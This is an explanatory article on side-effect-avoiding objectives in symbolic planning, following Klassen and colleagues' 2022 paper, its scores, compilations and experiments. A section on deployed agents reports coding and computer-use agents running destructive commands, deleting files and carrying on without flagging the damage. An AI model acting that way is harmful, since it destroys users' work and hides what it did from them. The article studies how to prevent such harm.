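# Planning to Avoid Side Effects: Impact Objectives in Symbolic Planning

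## What a planning goal leaves out

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of the world, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The goal usually specifies only a small part of the world, and the plan may change much else along the way. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen et al., 2022) defines three ways to count these unrequested changes, two of which consider what other agents can still do afterwards, and shows how an ordinary planner can keep each count as low as possible.

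### A robot, a vase and a detour

The paper uses STRIPS, one of the oldest formal languages for planning problems. It is named after a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for Shakey, an early mobile robot (Aiello and Georgievski, *Introduction to AI Planning*, 2024). A STRIPS problem consists of a set of fluents, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A fluent is a proposition about the world that actions can make true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and all other fluents are false.

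Suppose a robot stands at A and must get to B. A vase stands on the direct route, and the robot will break it if it goes that way. There is also a detour through C, which is clear. Four fluents are enough to describe this: `at_A`, `at_B`, `at_C` and `vase_intact`. The initial state is {`at_A`, `vase_intact`} and the goal is {`at_B`}. Each action has preconditions (fluents that must be true before the robot can take it), an add list (fluents it makes true) and a delete list (fluents it makes false):

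| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| move from A to B | `at_A` | `at_B` | `at_A`, `vase_intact` |
| move from A to C | `at_A` | `at_C` | `at_A` |
| move from C to B | `at_C` | `at_B` | `at_C` |

To apply an action *a* in a state *s*, the planner checks that *s* contains the action's preconditions. It then computes the next state as (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), which removes the facts in the delete list, adds those in the add list, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that the robot can carry out from the initial state and that ends in a state containing the goal. The direct route ends in {`at_B`} and the detour ends in {`at_B`, `vase_intact`}. Both routes are plans because both final states contain the goal, `at_B`.

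The two plans differ in cost. Each action has a numerical cost, the cost of a plan is the sum over its actions, and a cost-optimal planner returns a plan with the lowest total cost. If every move costs 1, the direct route costs 1 and the detour costs 2. The cost-optimal planner therefore sends the robot through the vase, which is the correct solution to the problem as written.

This kind of planning is "classical", meaning that the planner knows the full initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, and only the actions in the model change the state. A plan fixes its actions in advance, whereas a policy assigns an action to each state, so an agent following it can continue from whatever state it is in. A partial policy covers only some states. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward as it acts. This reward serves the same purpose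 as the goal in planning. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards.

### Indifference by omission

Klassen and colleagues first define a side effect informally, as any change to the state that results from executing the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The broken vase is a side effect, and so is the robot's departure from A, which happens on either route and which presumably nobody minds. The definition does not specify which side effects are harmful.

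The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues write that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". This is literally true of a STRIPS goal, which Klassen and colleagues (2022) describe in their conference slides as a set of fluents that have to become true while all other fluents can take any value. An optimiser that is indifferent to the vase will knock it over for any gain, and here the gain is one saved move.

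Adding `vase_intact` to the goal protects only this vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible for a designer to list and penalise every possible disruption. They also suggest that unrequested changes are likely to be bad on average, because the existing state of things may already reflect what people want. This is weak evidence about any particular change, but it makes "change less" a sensible default for someone who has no better information.

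Planning researchers had mostly overlooked the problem. Klassen and colleagues suggest this is because people typically design symbolic planning models by hand for a specific task, and often leave out the symbols needed to represent side effects. A modeller who cares only about routes would include just `at_A`, `at_B` and `at_C`. The goal then covers nearly everything in the model, so it doesn't look incomplete, even though the real robot would still break the vase.

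### Why learned models change the picture

The same group, without Xu, took the argument further in a position paper of the same year. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, consider what happens when a program learns the planning model from data, so that the person who writes the goal is no longer the person who built the model. Their definition of a side effect shifts accordingly. It now covers changes in the real world, whether or not the model predicts them. They describe six situations in which someone ends up with an incomplete goal:

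- The person does not foresee the side effect. They send the robot to B and never think of the vase. Building the model by hand might have forced them to think about that part of the room.
- The person misreads the fluents. They understand the world and they understand the model, but they are wrong about how one maps onto the other, for instance about how small an object must be before the predicate `small` applies to it. Someone who had chosen the vocabulary would rarely make this error.
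- The person does not know which fluents exist. They would like to protect the vase and have no idea that the model contains `vase_intact`. Again this is much likelier when a program chose the vocabulary.
- The vocabulary has no fluent for the side effect, so nobody can rule it out in the goal, at least not directly.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on that. A better goal might not help here, because a planner using the faulty model could still return the harmful plan.
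- The person expects the machine to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would. Learned models could bring in more untrained users, and software that turns plain-language instructions into planning goals could strengthen the expectation.

This is reasoning about what is plausible. The paper contains no experiment and no count of how often each situation arises.

A general-purpose learned model may contain many fluents that no particular user has in mind, which is an advantage as well as a risk. The planner can compute a plan's final state, compare it with the initial state and find every difference, including differences in fluents the user has never heard of. For the direct route, the comparison shows that `vase_intact` has changed. The planner can then prefer a plan with fewer such differences, or the system can ask the user which of them matter, without the user having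 had to foresee any of them.

All of this depends on the model including the fluent `vase_intact`. Without it, the direct route and the detour end in the same state, {`at_B`}. No measure of change based only on the model's states can then distinguish the two plans, and the planner chooses the direct route because its cost is lower. A designer could still forbid the move from A to B, but only if they already knew about the vase. Klassen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, which needs representations rich enough to capture, for example, whether a vase is broken.

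The position paper called for more effort on learning effects beyond those relevant to one objective, but current methods for learning a vocabulary tend to favour whatever helps with the tasks at hand. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to tidy a table and operate a juicer from a handful of demonstrations. In most of their test domains, a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, proposed more than 100 distinct predicates (a predicate is a template for fluents, such as "on the floor" for any object). An optimisation procedure then kept a small subset, scored by how well it supported planning on the demonstrated tasks. They had good reason to prune, since the version that kept every predicate failed entirely. But a predicate for a vase that played no part in the demonstrations would not improve the score, so the procedure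 would presumably drop it. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also selects predicates by planning performance, and its prompt asks for "a small set" of the most essential new ones.

A planner could use the discarded predicates to check plans while leaving them out of the search. They would be noisy, though. Athalye and colleagues attributed all of their real-world failures to the vision-language model misjudging whether a predicate was true.

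### Goals and models that people no longer write by hand

Language models now do much of the translation that the position paper anticipated. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, surveyed nearly 80 works that use language models to help construct planning problems, mostly in PDDL, the standard file format for them. They conclude that such systems can produce files that a planner accepts and solves, but that it remains uncertain whether the files match what people wanted. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) compares six language models at translating goals and reports cases in which they produced a PDDL goal even though the planning model could not properly express the request. In these cases, the user gets a goal that looks complete, with no warning that the planning model lacks the necessary vocabulary.

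Spelling out the constraints in words is not a safe remedy either. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding one-sentence constraints to standard planning benchmarks consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models. Newer models may well perform better.

*Agent+P* (Ma, Xiao and Ye, 2025) shows that an automatically built model can be useful with very little vocabulary. The system helps language-model agents navigate phone apps. It analyses an app's code to draw a graph of its screens and the taps that lead from one to another, and it corrects the graph while the agent uses the app. A language model picks the screen that fits the user's request, and a classical planner computes the shortest path there. On the apps where existing agents failed most often, the system raised the success rate of one agent from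 24.32% to 38.64%, and that of OpenAI's computer-using agent from 58.14% to 62.79%.

The model has only five predicates, which record where the agent is, which screens connect, which screens it has visited, which screen is the target and whether the agent has reached it. The only action is to navigate. A tap that opens a menu would therefore have the same description and cost as a tap that deletes a calendar entry on the way to the next screen. The predicates come from a fixed template, so program analysis adds more screens but no new kinds of fact. Ma and colleagues measured success, steps and time, but not whether any of the shortest paths did damage.

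Agents that act on real computers do cause this sort of damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) documents severe unintended behaviour by computer-use agents on harmless requests, and attributes it partly to the difficulty of conveying a user's full intentions in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where a report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The incidents had several causes, including deliberate attacks and instructions that the agent ignored, so the reports do not measure the harm from incomplete goals alone.

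Their controlled test comes closer. The researchers wrote 11 tasks, each in a project of 10 to 41 lines of code, and asked an agent to do something ordinary, such as run a linter (a program that checks code for errors), clean up build files or migrate data. Each command also did something destructive, for instance deleting source files or resetting a configuration. The destructive step was harder to find in some tasks than in others. In three tasks it was in a single readable script, and in three more a build file called a second script. Two used chains of at least three files, and the last three used compiled programs without source code.

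Four agents attempted the tasks with their usual safeguards:

- Claude Code failed ten. In the eleventh it decompiled the program, saw what it would do and asked the user first.
- Copilot also failed ten and asked the user in the remaining one.
- Gemini failed nine and never managed to run the command in the other two.
- Codex asked for permission every time, because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its question showed the command and not the effects, so Zhong and colleagues did not count this as preventing the harm.

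They then ran Claude Code on YoloFS, a filesystem they had designed that holds back all changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent received a list of the files the command had created, changed or deleted, and it could return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers gave it no hint to watch for damage. In 8 of the 11 tasks, the agent undid the damage on its own. For example, after the linter deleted two files, the agent remarked that this was unusual for a linting tool and returned to an earlier snapshot.

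The set of tasks is small, the researchers built the traps, and only one agent used the new filesystem. These agents are also not symbolic planners, and the check happens after the command has run, whereas a planner would check before acting. Still, the comparison of Claude Code with and without the new filesystem is fairly clean, and it supports the hope expressed in the position paper. The request was just as incomplete in both cases, but a fuller record of what had changed was enough to catch most of the harm.

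In the other three tasks, the agent had the same list and accepted the changes, which left the user to reject them. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment.

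## Choosing what the plan should preserve

A planner that can list every change a plan makes still needs a way to compare plans. Klassen and colleagues score each plan by its changes and look for the plan with the lowest score. They define several scores, which differ mainly in how much information the planner needs about the other people, animals or machines in the environment.

### Staying close to the initial state

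The simplest approach is to change as little as possible. Let *s*₀ be the initial state, *s*′ a plan's final state, and *d* a function that measures the distance between two states. A change-minimising plan reaches the goal with the smallest possible *d*(*s*′, *s*₀).

Amodei and colleagues had considered a similar penalty for learning agents and called it "very naive". The agent would resist every change, including those caused by natural processes or the actions of others. If someone took a book off a shelf while the robot was working, the robot would have a reason to put it back. Klassen and colleagues reply that this matters less in their setting, because in classical planning only the agent's actions change the state while the plan runs.

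This answers the objection within the model, but people do move books while robots are working. A robot that planned each task separately would take the current state as its starting point, so it would have no reason to undo what people did between tasks. But if it replanned halfway through a task and still compared everything with the original state, it would again have a reason to undo people's changes.

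Amodei and colleagues also warned that such penalties can be very sensitive to how the designer represents the state. A spinning fan could count as unchanging or as constantly changing. Classical planning has the same problem. If a model describes a bookshelf with five fluents and the vase with one, rearranging the books may incur a larger penalty than breaking the vase.

### Counting changed fluents

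In STRIPS, the obvious distance is the number of fluents outside the goal whose truth values differ between *s*₀ and *s*′. Each such difference is a fluent side effect, and a fluent-preserving plan is one with the fewest fluent side effects. For the robot and the vase, the direct route has two (the robot is no longer at A and the vase is no longer intact) and the detour has one. The detour is therefore the fluent-preserving plan, however many moves it takes.

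The best argument for this count is that it needs only the planning problem, so nobody has to guess what other people want. But it gives the robot's departure from A the same weight as the broken vase. The departure doesn't affect the ranking, since it happens in every plan that reaches the goal. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, an earlier version of the work, call such changes necessary side effects. They point out that if a necessary side effect is dangerous, the agent should perhaps not pursue the goal at all.

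A designer who knows what matters can give some fluents more weight, or can forbid certain changes outright. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed two kinds of constraint for classical planners:

- `dont-disturb` forbids the agent from making a condition false at any point, even if it then cannot reach its goal. Told to free up disk space, a software agent would have to refuse if the only way was to delete valuable files.
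- `restore` lets the agent make a condition false as long as it repairs the damage by the end. An agent that uncompresses files to search them would compress them again. If a `restore` constraint conflicts with the goal, the goal wins.

Both constraints use the state the agent found as their baseline, so the agent doesn't have to clean up after others. `dont-disturb` gives firmer protection than anything in the 2022 paper, which uses side effects only to rank plans that reach the goal, so they never stop the planner from returning a plan. However, `dont-disturb` requires someone to know in advance what to put on the list.

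### Counting what others can no longer do

Whether a change is harmful often depends on whom it affects. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its task still holding a screwdriver, which may suit the robot but is bad for everyone else who needs the tool. Amodei and colleagues had similarly described side effects as a proxy for harm to the interests of others, so there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

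The 2022 paper therefore looks at what other agents can still achieve. It assumes a shared environment where each agent has its own actions. The acting agent carries out its whole plan first, and then some agent, possibly the same one, gets a turn. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who share a kitchen and cook one at a time, each trying not to spoil things for whoever comes next. The agents do not negotiate, and the acting agent does not count on anyone's cooperation.

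Suppose another agent *i* could reach a goal *Ĝ* from *s*₀ using its own actions. The plan has a goal side effect if no sequence of *i*'s actions reaches *Ĝ* from *s*′. Measuring the planning agent's abilities instead of *i*'s could miss this side effect. For example, a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter agent may no longer be able to use it.

To score a plan, the planner needs the set *H* of possible future goals, each paired with the agent that might pursue it, and a weight *w* for each pair. The goal score is the total weight of the pairs that the plan has ruled out:

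goal score = Σ *w*(*Ĝ*, *i*) · 𝟙[*i* cannot reach *Ĝ* from *s*′], summed over all pairs (*Ĝ*, *i*) in *H*

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If all weights are 1, the score is the number of lost goals. A goal-preserving plan is one with the lowest score. The planner needs to know what goals the other agents might have and what they can do, but not how they would pursue those goals.

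The test for policy side effects is stricter. Here *H* pairs each goal with a particular policy that would have reached it from *s*₀, and the plan has a policy side effect if following that policy from *s*′ no longer leads to the goal. The policy score is the same weighted sum with this condition in the bracket, and a policy-preserving plan minimizes it. The planner needs much more information, since it must know how others would act as well as what they want. But preserving their policies saves them the effort of replanning. It also protects an agent that doesn't know anything has changed and would otherwise keep following a policy that no longer works, a case Klassen and McIlraith raise in the preliminary report.

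The 2022 paper improves on that report by using policies instead of fixed plans. Suppose you plan to open a cupboard and take out a pan, but the robot has already left the cupboard open. If the model allows "open" only on a closed cupboard, your fixed plan fails at its first step, and this counts as a side effect even though the robot saved you some work. A policy can start from the new state and take out the pan directly.

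Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect. If no sequence of *i*'s actions reaches the goal, the sequence *i*'s policy produces cannot reach it either. The reverse does not hold, because a different sequence may still reach the goal when the policy's sequence no longer does.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a small grid world. A robot truck has to drive to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell, and nobody can pass through walls. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. *H* therefore contains three goals, each with a weight of 1. The truck can clean up to three cells.

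| What the truck cleans | What the animals can still reach | Goal score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None of the three goals | 3 | 3 |
| Cells that leave a way to the tree and the fountain | The tree, and the fountain by a new path | 1 | 2 |
| Cells on both of the beaver's routes | The tree and the wood | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the beaver has lost the wood, which counts in both scores. The raccoon can still get to the fountain but not by its original path, which counts only in the policy score. According to the preliminary report, saving all three goals would take four cleanings, so a goal score of 1 is the best the truck can achieve. Counting fluents does not help the animals, because oil on a cell they need counts no more than oil anywhere else. In the group's tests, the fluent-preserving plan still made all three goals unachievable.

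The two cleaning plans have the same goal score, although one leaves something for each animal and the other leaves nothing for the raccoon. A planner that minimises the policy score picks the plan that leaves nothing for the raccoon, partly because the score sums over goals rather than animals. The beaver has two goals in *H*, so it has twice the raccoon's influence on the score.

A general weakness of the policy score is that it treats a detour and a complete loss as equally bad. Suppose one plan forces two agents to find new routes, while another leaves one agent undisturbed but makes the other's goal impossible. With weights of 1, the first plan has a goal score of 0 and a policy score of 2, while the second scores 1 on both. Minimizing the policy score therefore selects the second plan, even though it makes a goal impossible. For agents that can replan easily, the goal score seems the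 better guide.

### Where the goals and weights come from

Klassen and colleagues offer two interpretations of the weights. A weight can be the probability that the next agent to act will be *i* and will want *Ĝ*. A goal-preserving plan then maximises the chance that whoever comes next can still do what they want. A weight can also express how important it is to keep a goal available, even if nobody is likely to pursue it. For example, hardly anyone will want to use a fire exit on a given day, so its weight would be tiny if weights were probabilities, and a robot might well park in front of it. The weight would be large if it measured importance instead.

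The weights can also change what happens to the raccoon. If the two animals are equally likely to act next, and the beaver is equally likely to want the tree or the wood, the weights are ½ for the fountain and ¼ for each of the beaver's goals. Keeping the tree and the fountain then gives a goal score of ¼, while keeping both of the beaver's goals gives ½, so the tie disappears and the raccoon gets its fountain. On the policy score, however, the plan that serves both animals comes to ¾, because the raccoon's detour counts in full, and the plan that serves only the beaver still wins with a lower score of ½.

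In the 2022 paper, someone supplies *H*, but Klassen and McIlraith suggest that the probabilities could come from experience, because many goals recur. Visitors to a library, for example, often want to check out a book. The researchers think it reasonable for the acting agent to know what others may want, but less reasonable for it to know who will act next and with which goal. The probabilities might also come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from how they behave. The group later proposed this method as a source of similar information for learning agents, but left it to future work.

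*H* may contain only goals that were initially reachable, so a plan gets no credit for making new goals reachable. It also loses no credit for making a goal harder to reach. If the raccoon's trip became ten times as long, the goal score would stay the same. Klassen and colleagues mention a variant that would account for this added difficulty, but do not develop it.

### What the scores miss

The goal score accounts for only the goal that someone pursues immediately after the plan, and it is calculated by checking each goal in *H* separately, starting from the same state. Suppose a kitchen has two eggs, an omelette takes one egg, and each of two roommates may want an omelette. If the robot uses one egg, either roommate could still make an omelette with the remaining egg, so the goal score is 0, even though there is no longer enough for both. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment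 is "somewhat myopic" in not considering sequences of future goals.

They also acknowledge that in a true multi-agent environment, others act at the same time. The scores depend only on the state at the end of the plan, so a robot could block a corridor for an hour and still get a perfect score if it moved out of the way before finishing. The preliminary report has a similar example of an agent that leaves the front door open while it buys groceries and locks it only on its return. Klassen and McIlraith define an alternative that adds up the distance from the initial state after every action, so that a door left open for longer counts for more. They did not work out how to compute such plans. The measure also compares everything with the initial state, so outside a classical model it would be open to the original objection that the agent would resist other people's changes.

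A more serious problem arises when the designer leaves a goal out of *H*. If the designer forgot the raccoon, the plan that cleans both of the beaver's routes would score 0, and the result would show no sign of the omission. Klassen and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that a robot could even disrupt the environment further to protect the goals in *H*, and so prevent others that were not taken into account. Counting fluents avoids this gap because it covers everything in the model. A designer could use it to choose between plans with equal goal scores, but this would not protect an unlisted goal when sacrificing it improves the goal score.

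The same statement warns that someone could use these techniques to restrict what others can do. The definition makes this easy because it allows any real number as a weight, and when a weight is negative, making the corresponding goal unreachable lowers the score.

Planning researchers had already studied deliberate obstruction. In Stackelberg planning, which Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues introduced in *Stackelberg Planning* (2018), a "leader" acts first and a "follower" then tries to reach a goal. The leader's only aim is to raise the cost of the follower's best plan as much as possible while keeping its own cost low. If the follower can no longer reach the goal, the follower's cost is infinite. The solution is the full set of best trade-offs, in which the leader cannot lower its own cost without also lowering the follower's.

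This is the same two-phase structure with the opposite aim, and its main uses are defensive. A network's owner can play the leader and look for the lowest-cost fixes that hinder an attacker. Modeling a saboteur can show how much damage a road network can take before deliveries suffer. The follower's cost is also a finer measure than the goal score, because it rises when a goal becomes harder but not impossible. But computing it takes a lot of work, because the only general method so far, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024), searches over the leader's possible plans and solves a separate planning problem for each. Saboteurs already had this tool, so the 2022 paper probably adds little to the danger.

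### Changes to what people know

If a robot changes your password, a plan for logging in still exists, which is to type the new password. The goal score therefore records no loss, even though you don't know the new password. The policy score does better because it records a loss when your policy of typing the old password fails. But neither score represents what you know or believe.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the term for changes to others' knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. Some are false beliefs, as when someone eats the cake in the fridge and you still expect to have it after dinner. Others are cases of ignorance, as with the password. True beliefs can also do harm. If an assistant correctly tells you that the mall is open during a pandemic, you may go there and catch the disease. In a talk with the same title, McIlraith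 (2023) argued that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see a broken vase and respond to it but can't inspect someone else's beliefs.

The group tested the idea with a learning agent in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person comes in who did not see what the robot did and cannot see into closed cupboards. Each action carries a one-point penalty. The researchers compared three robots. The first considered only its own task. The second also considered the person but assumed they could see everything. The third took into account what the person would actually have observed.

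- The person wants either dishes or utensils, and expects to find them in their usual cupboards. The robot that considered only its task put everything in the nearest cupboard, which cost a person looking for dishes 7 points. A person who would check only one cupboard never found them. The robot that took the person's observations into account put everything back where it belonged, at a cost of 4 points to itself.
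- The floor is wet, and a sign warns of it. The first two robots knocked the sign over on their way, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. The third went around it, which cost 2 points.
- There is expired food in a cupboard. The first two robots left the door open, so the person saw the food, ate it and got sick. The third took one extra step to close the door.

The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the robot had unusually good information about how the person would behave. The experiments show that assuming people can see everything leads to real mistakes, but they don't show that a robot could learn what people believe. The robot also didn't represent beliefs explicitly, so it avoided creating a false belief only when that belief would lower the person's score.

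Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, return to symbolic planning and represent beliefs explicitly. They describe the 2022 method as creating a preference against each possible negative side effect, and extend this to preferences about beliefs. For example, a robot might have to move an object to the kitchen and prefer that Bob knows where it is but Alice does not. Each preference has a weight, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies preferences with the greatest total weight. Preferences can also be generic, such as a preference for everyone to have correct beliefs about every fact. Beliefs are judged from one agent's point of view, so a "correct" belief is one that agrees with what this agent takes to be true.

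They tried this on existing test problems in which agents pass on secrets and may lie. In the largest, with eight agents, a planner given only the goal found a plan of 7 actions. When also given preferences for correct beliefs, it found a plan of 32 actions that satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. A plan can satisfy at most 64, since no agent can believe both a statement and its opposite. The planner used most of the extra actions to tell agents things, which goes beyond avoiding side effects. These preferences reward a correct belief whether or not the agent held it at the start. To protect only existing knowledge, a designer would have to generate the preferences from what each agent initially knows.

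One of the four types of preference tested is for misconceptions, where an agent believes something false. When these preferences had a positive weight, the planner found a 27-action plan for the same problem that satisfied 52 of the 128.

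## Computing the plan and judging the result

Klassen and colleagues find the plan with the lowest score by rewriting the planning problem so that the score becomes the cost an ordinary planner minimises. Planning researchers call this a compilation. An existing planner solves the rewritten problem, and the first part of its solution is the robot's plan.

### Paying for what the plan loses

The device comes from research on soft goals, which a plan may leave unachieved in exchange for a penalty. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that planners need no special support for soft goals. Their method adds an `end` action, after which no ordinary action is possible. For each soft goal, the planner must then either "collect" it, which adds no penalty but requires the goal to be true, or "forgo" it, which adds a penalty equal to the goal's value. On six problem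 sets from a 2008 planning competition, the best specialised soft-goal planner solved 71 of 180 problems, while an ordinary planner solved 78 of the rewritten versions.

To count fluent side effects, Klassen and colleagues give every fluent outside the goal a soft goal of keeping its initial value. The `end` action requires the original goal to be true. After it, the planner has to mark each of these fluents as preserved, which is free, or as lost, which costs 1. It can use the "preserved" mark only if the fluent has its initial value, and the "lost" mark only if it doesn't. For the robot and the vase, the marks are:

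| Route | `at_A` | `at_C` | `vase_intact` | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | lost (1) | preserved (0) | lost (1) | 2 |
| Detour | lost (1) | preserved (0) | preserved (0) | 1 |

The detour passes through C, but `at_C` is false at both the start and the end, so it counts as preserved. The moves have zero cost, and a cost-optimal planner now returns the detour.

The planner could make these three marks in six orders, all with the same result, and the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of fluents. Keyder and Geffner avoid this by fixing one arbitrary order in advance. Klassen and colleagues do the same in all their experiments.

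### Checking whether a policy still works

For policy side effects, the planner has to know whether another agent's policy would still succeed from the state the robot leaves behind. The compilation works this out in advance by regression, which reasons backwards from a goal. For a set of fluents φ and an action *a*, the regression of φ through *a* is

R(φ, *a*) = (φ \ Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*), provided that *a* deletes nothing in φ.

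This is the set of fluents that must be true before *a* for φ to be true afterwards. If *a* deletes any fluent in φ, no earlier state can make φ true after *a*, so the regression is undefined.

Suppose again that you plan to open a cupboard and take out a pan. Opening the cupboard requires `closed`, deletes it and adds `opened`. Taking the pan requires `opened` and `pan_inside`, deletes `pan_inside` and adds `have_pan`. Regressing the goal through the last action, and then through both, gives three conditions under which you can still succeed:

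- With no actions left to take, `have_pan` must already be true.
- With only the pan left to take, `opened` and `pan_inside` must be true.
- With both actions left, `closed` and `pan_inside` must be true.

Your policy finds the shortest remaining part of the plan whose condition holds and continues from there. In the rewritten problem, the planner can mark your goal as preserved if any of the three conditions holds after `end`. Otherwise it has to use the "lost" mark, which carries a penalty equal to the goal's weight. There is no penalty if the robot has left the cupboard open, because the condition for taking the pan holds, but there is one if it has put the pan in the dishwasher, because none of the conditions holds. The preliminary report by Klassen and McIlraith used only the last of the three conditions, so it counted the open cupboard as a loss.

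This check takes little computation because the planner only compares a state with a list of conditions. It is also narrower than the definition of a policy side effect, which allows any policy. The compilation handles only policies that come from a single plan in this way, and someone has to supply that plan.

### Letting the other agents try

No such list of conditions is available for goal side effects, because the other agent may use any sequence of its own actions. The planner has to search for a sequence, and it does this within the same rewritten plan, which continues past the robot's last action to include the other agents' actions.

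In the wildlife example, the truck drives to the factory, cleaning the cells needed to leave a way to the tree and the fountain. A `clone` action then copies the truth value of every fluent. A `reset` action gives the beaver its turn, the beaver walks to the tree, and the planner marks that goal as preserved. After another reset, the planner marks the wood as lost and adds a penalty of 1, since the beaver can't reach it. A final reset restores the state for the raccoon, which walks to the fountain by its new path. The plan's total penalty is 1, which is the truck's goal score.

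The resets keep one animal's trip from affecting the next. To do this, the preliminary report used a separate copy of the world for each goal, and the truck's actions changed all the copies in parallel. The 2022 version needs only one copy, regardless of the number of goals. However, `clone` and `reset` need conditional effects, which depend on the state in which the action is applied, and not every planner accepts these.

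### What the theorems guarantee

Klassen and colleagues prove an equivalence theorem for each compilation. If a planner finds an optimal plan for the rewritten problem, the acting agent's part of that plan has the lowest possible score in the original problem. Conversely, every plan with the lowest score begins some optimal plan for the rewritten problem, so the compilation excludes none of the best plans.

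*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, also proves that the cost of any rewritten plan, optimal or not, is at least the score of the acting agent's part. A planner that runs out of time can therefore still report an upper limit on the side effects of its best plan so far.

The policy and goal theorems rely on the rule that *H* contains only goals that were achievable at the start. The compilations do not check this, so another program has to remove the pairs that break this rule. Otherwise the planner could lower its cost by making an unreachable goal reachable.

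The proofs also require weights that are zero or positive. In the policy and goal versions, the planner may use the "lost" mark even when the goal is still achievable, and only the penalty makes this unfavorable. A negative weight would turn the penalty into a reward, so the planner would use the mark without obstructing anyone. These compilations therefore cannot compute a score that uses negative weights to favor blocking other agents, although such a score can be defined.

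### The experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the compilations on the wildlife problem and on adaptations of three standard planning domains, which they chose because agents can get in each other's way. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a painted one. In storage, hoists move crates into depots. They wrote the possible future goals by hand and gave each a weight of 1.

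Klassen and colleagues used LM-Cut for most runs. *LM-Cut* (Helmert and Domshlak, 2011) describes it as a search that finds optimal plans with the help of a cost estimate. *Optimal Planning in the Presence of Conditional Effects* (Röger, Pommerening and Helmert, 2014) explains that this estimate could not handle conditional effects and proposes an extension. Because of this limitation, Klassen and colleagues used LAMA for the goal version and let it run to completion. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) says that it finds a first plan quickly and then keeps looking for better ones until it has exhausted the possibilities or someone interrupts it.

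The table gives the side effects of each plan. In each cell, the first number is for standard planning, which ignores side effects.

| Problem | Changed fluents: standard / fluent-preserving | Policy side effects: standard / fluent-preserving / policy-preserving | Goal side effects: standard / fluent-preserving / goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 / 13 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| zeno-a | 7 / 5 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
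| zeno-b | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| zeno-c | 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| floortile-a | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| floortile-b | 5 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| floortile-c | 5 / 1 | 8 / 5 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| storage-a | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| storage-b | 8 / 5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| storage-c | 14 / 10 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 0 |

Two more problems, storage-c2 and storage-c3, repeat storage-c with extra objects and have the same counts.

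The policy version has the clearest results. Policy side effects fell in 8 of the 10 distinct problems and disappeared in five of those. There is much less evidence for the goal version, because standard planning caused no goal side effects in 7 of the 10 problems, which left nothing to reduce. The goal version improved the results in the other three.

Minimizing the number of changed fluents helped other agents only sometimes. It removed the goal side effects in floortile-c and storage-c but did not help the animals. In floortile-a, it raised goal side effects from 0 to 1, because the plan changed two fluents instead of six but left another robot unable to achieve a goal. Part of this may be luck, since several plans can tie for the fewest changed fluents, and the objective doesn't favor one that leaves the other robots alone. Standard planning's zeros may also depend on which of several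 equally good plans the planner returned.

Since the theorems guarantee the lowest score, the experiments mainly show how much the score could be improved on these problems. Klassen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and say it is hard to draw conclusions about the number of side effects, because so much depends on the domain. They don't report plan lengths, so the results don't show how much extra work the robots did to avoid side effects.

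### Running times

Standard planning took about half a second per problem. With compilation time included, every other version took at least ten times as long. The goal version was usually the slowest, at 14 to 97 seconds of planning, probably because the planner also has to find plans for the other agents.

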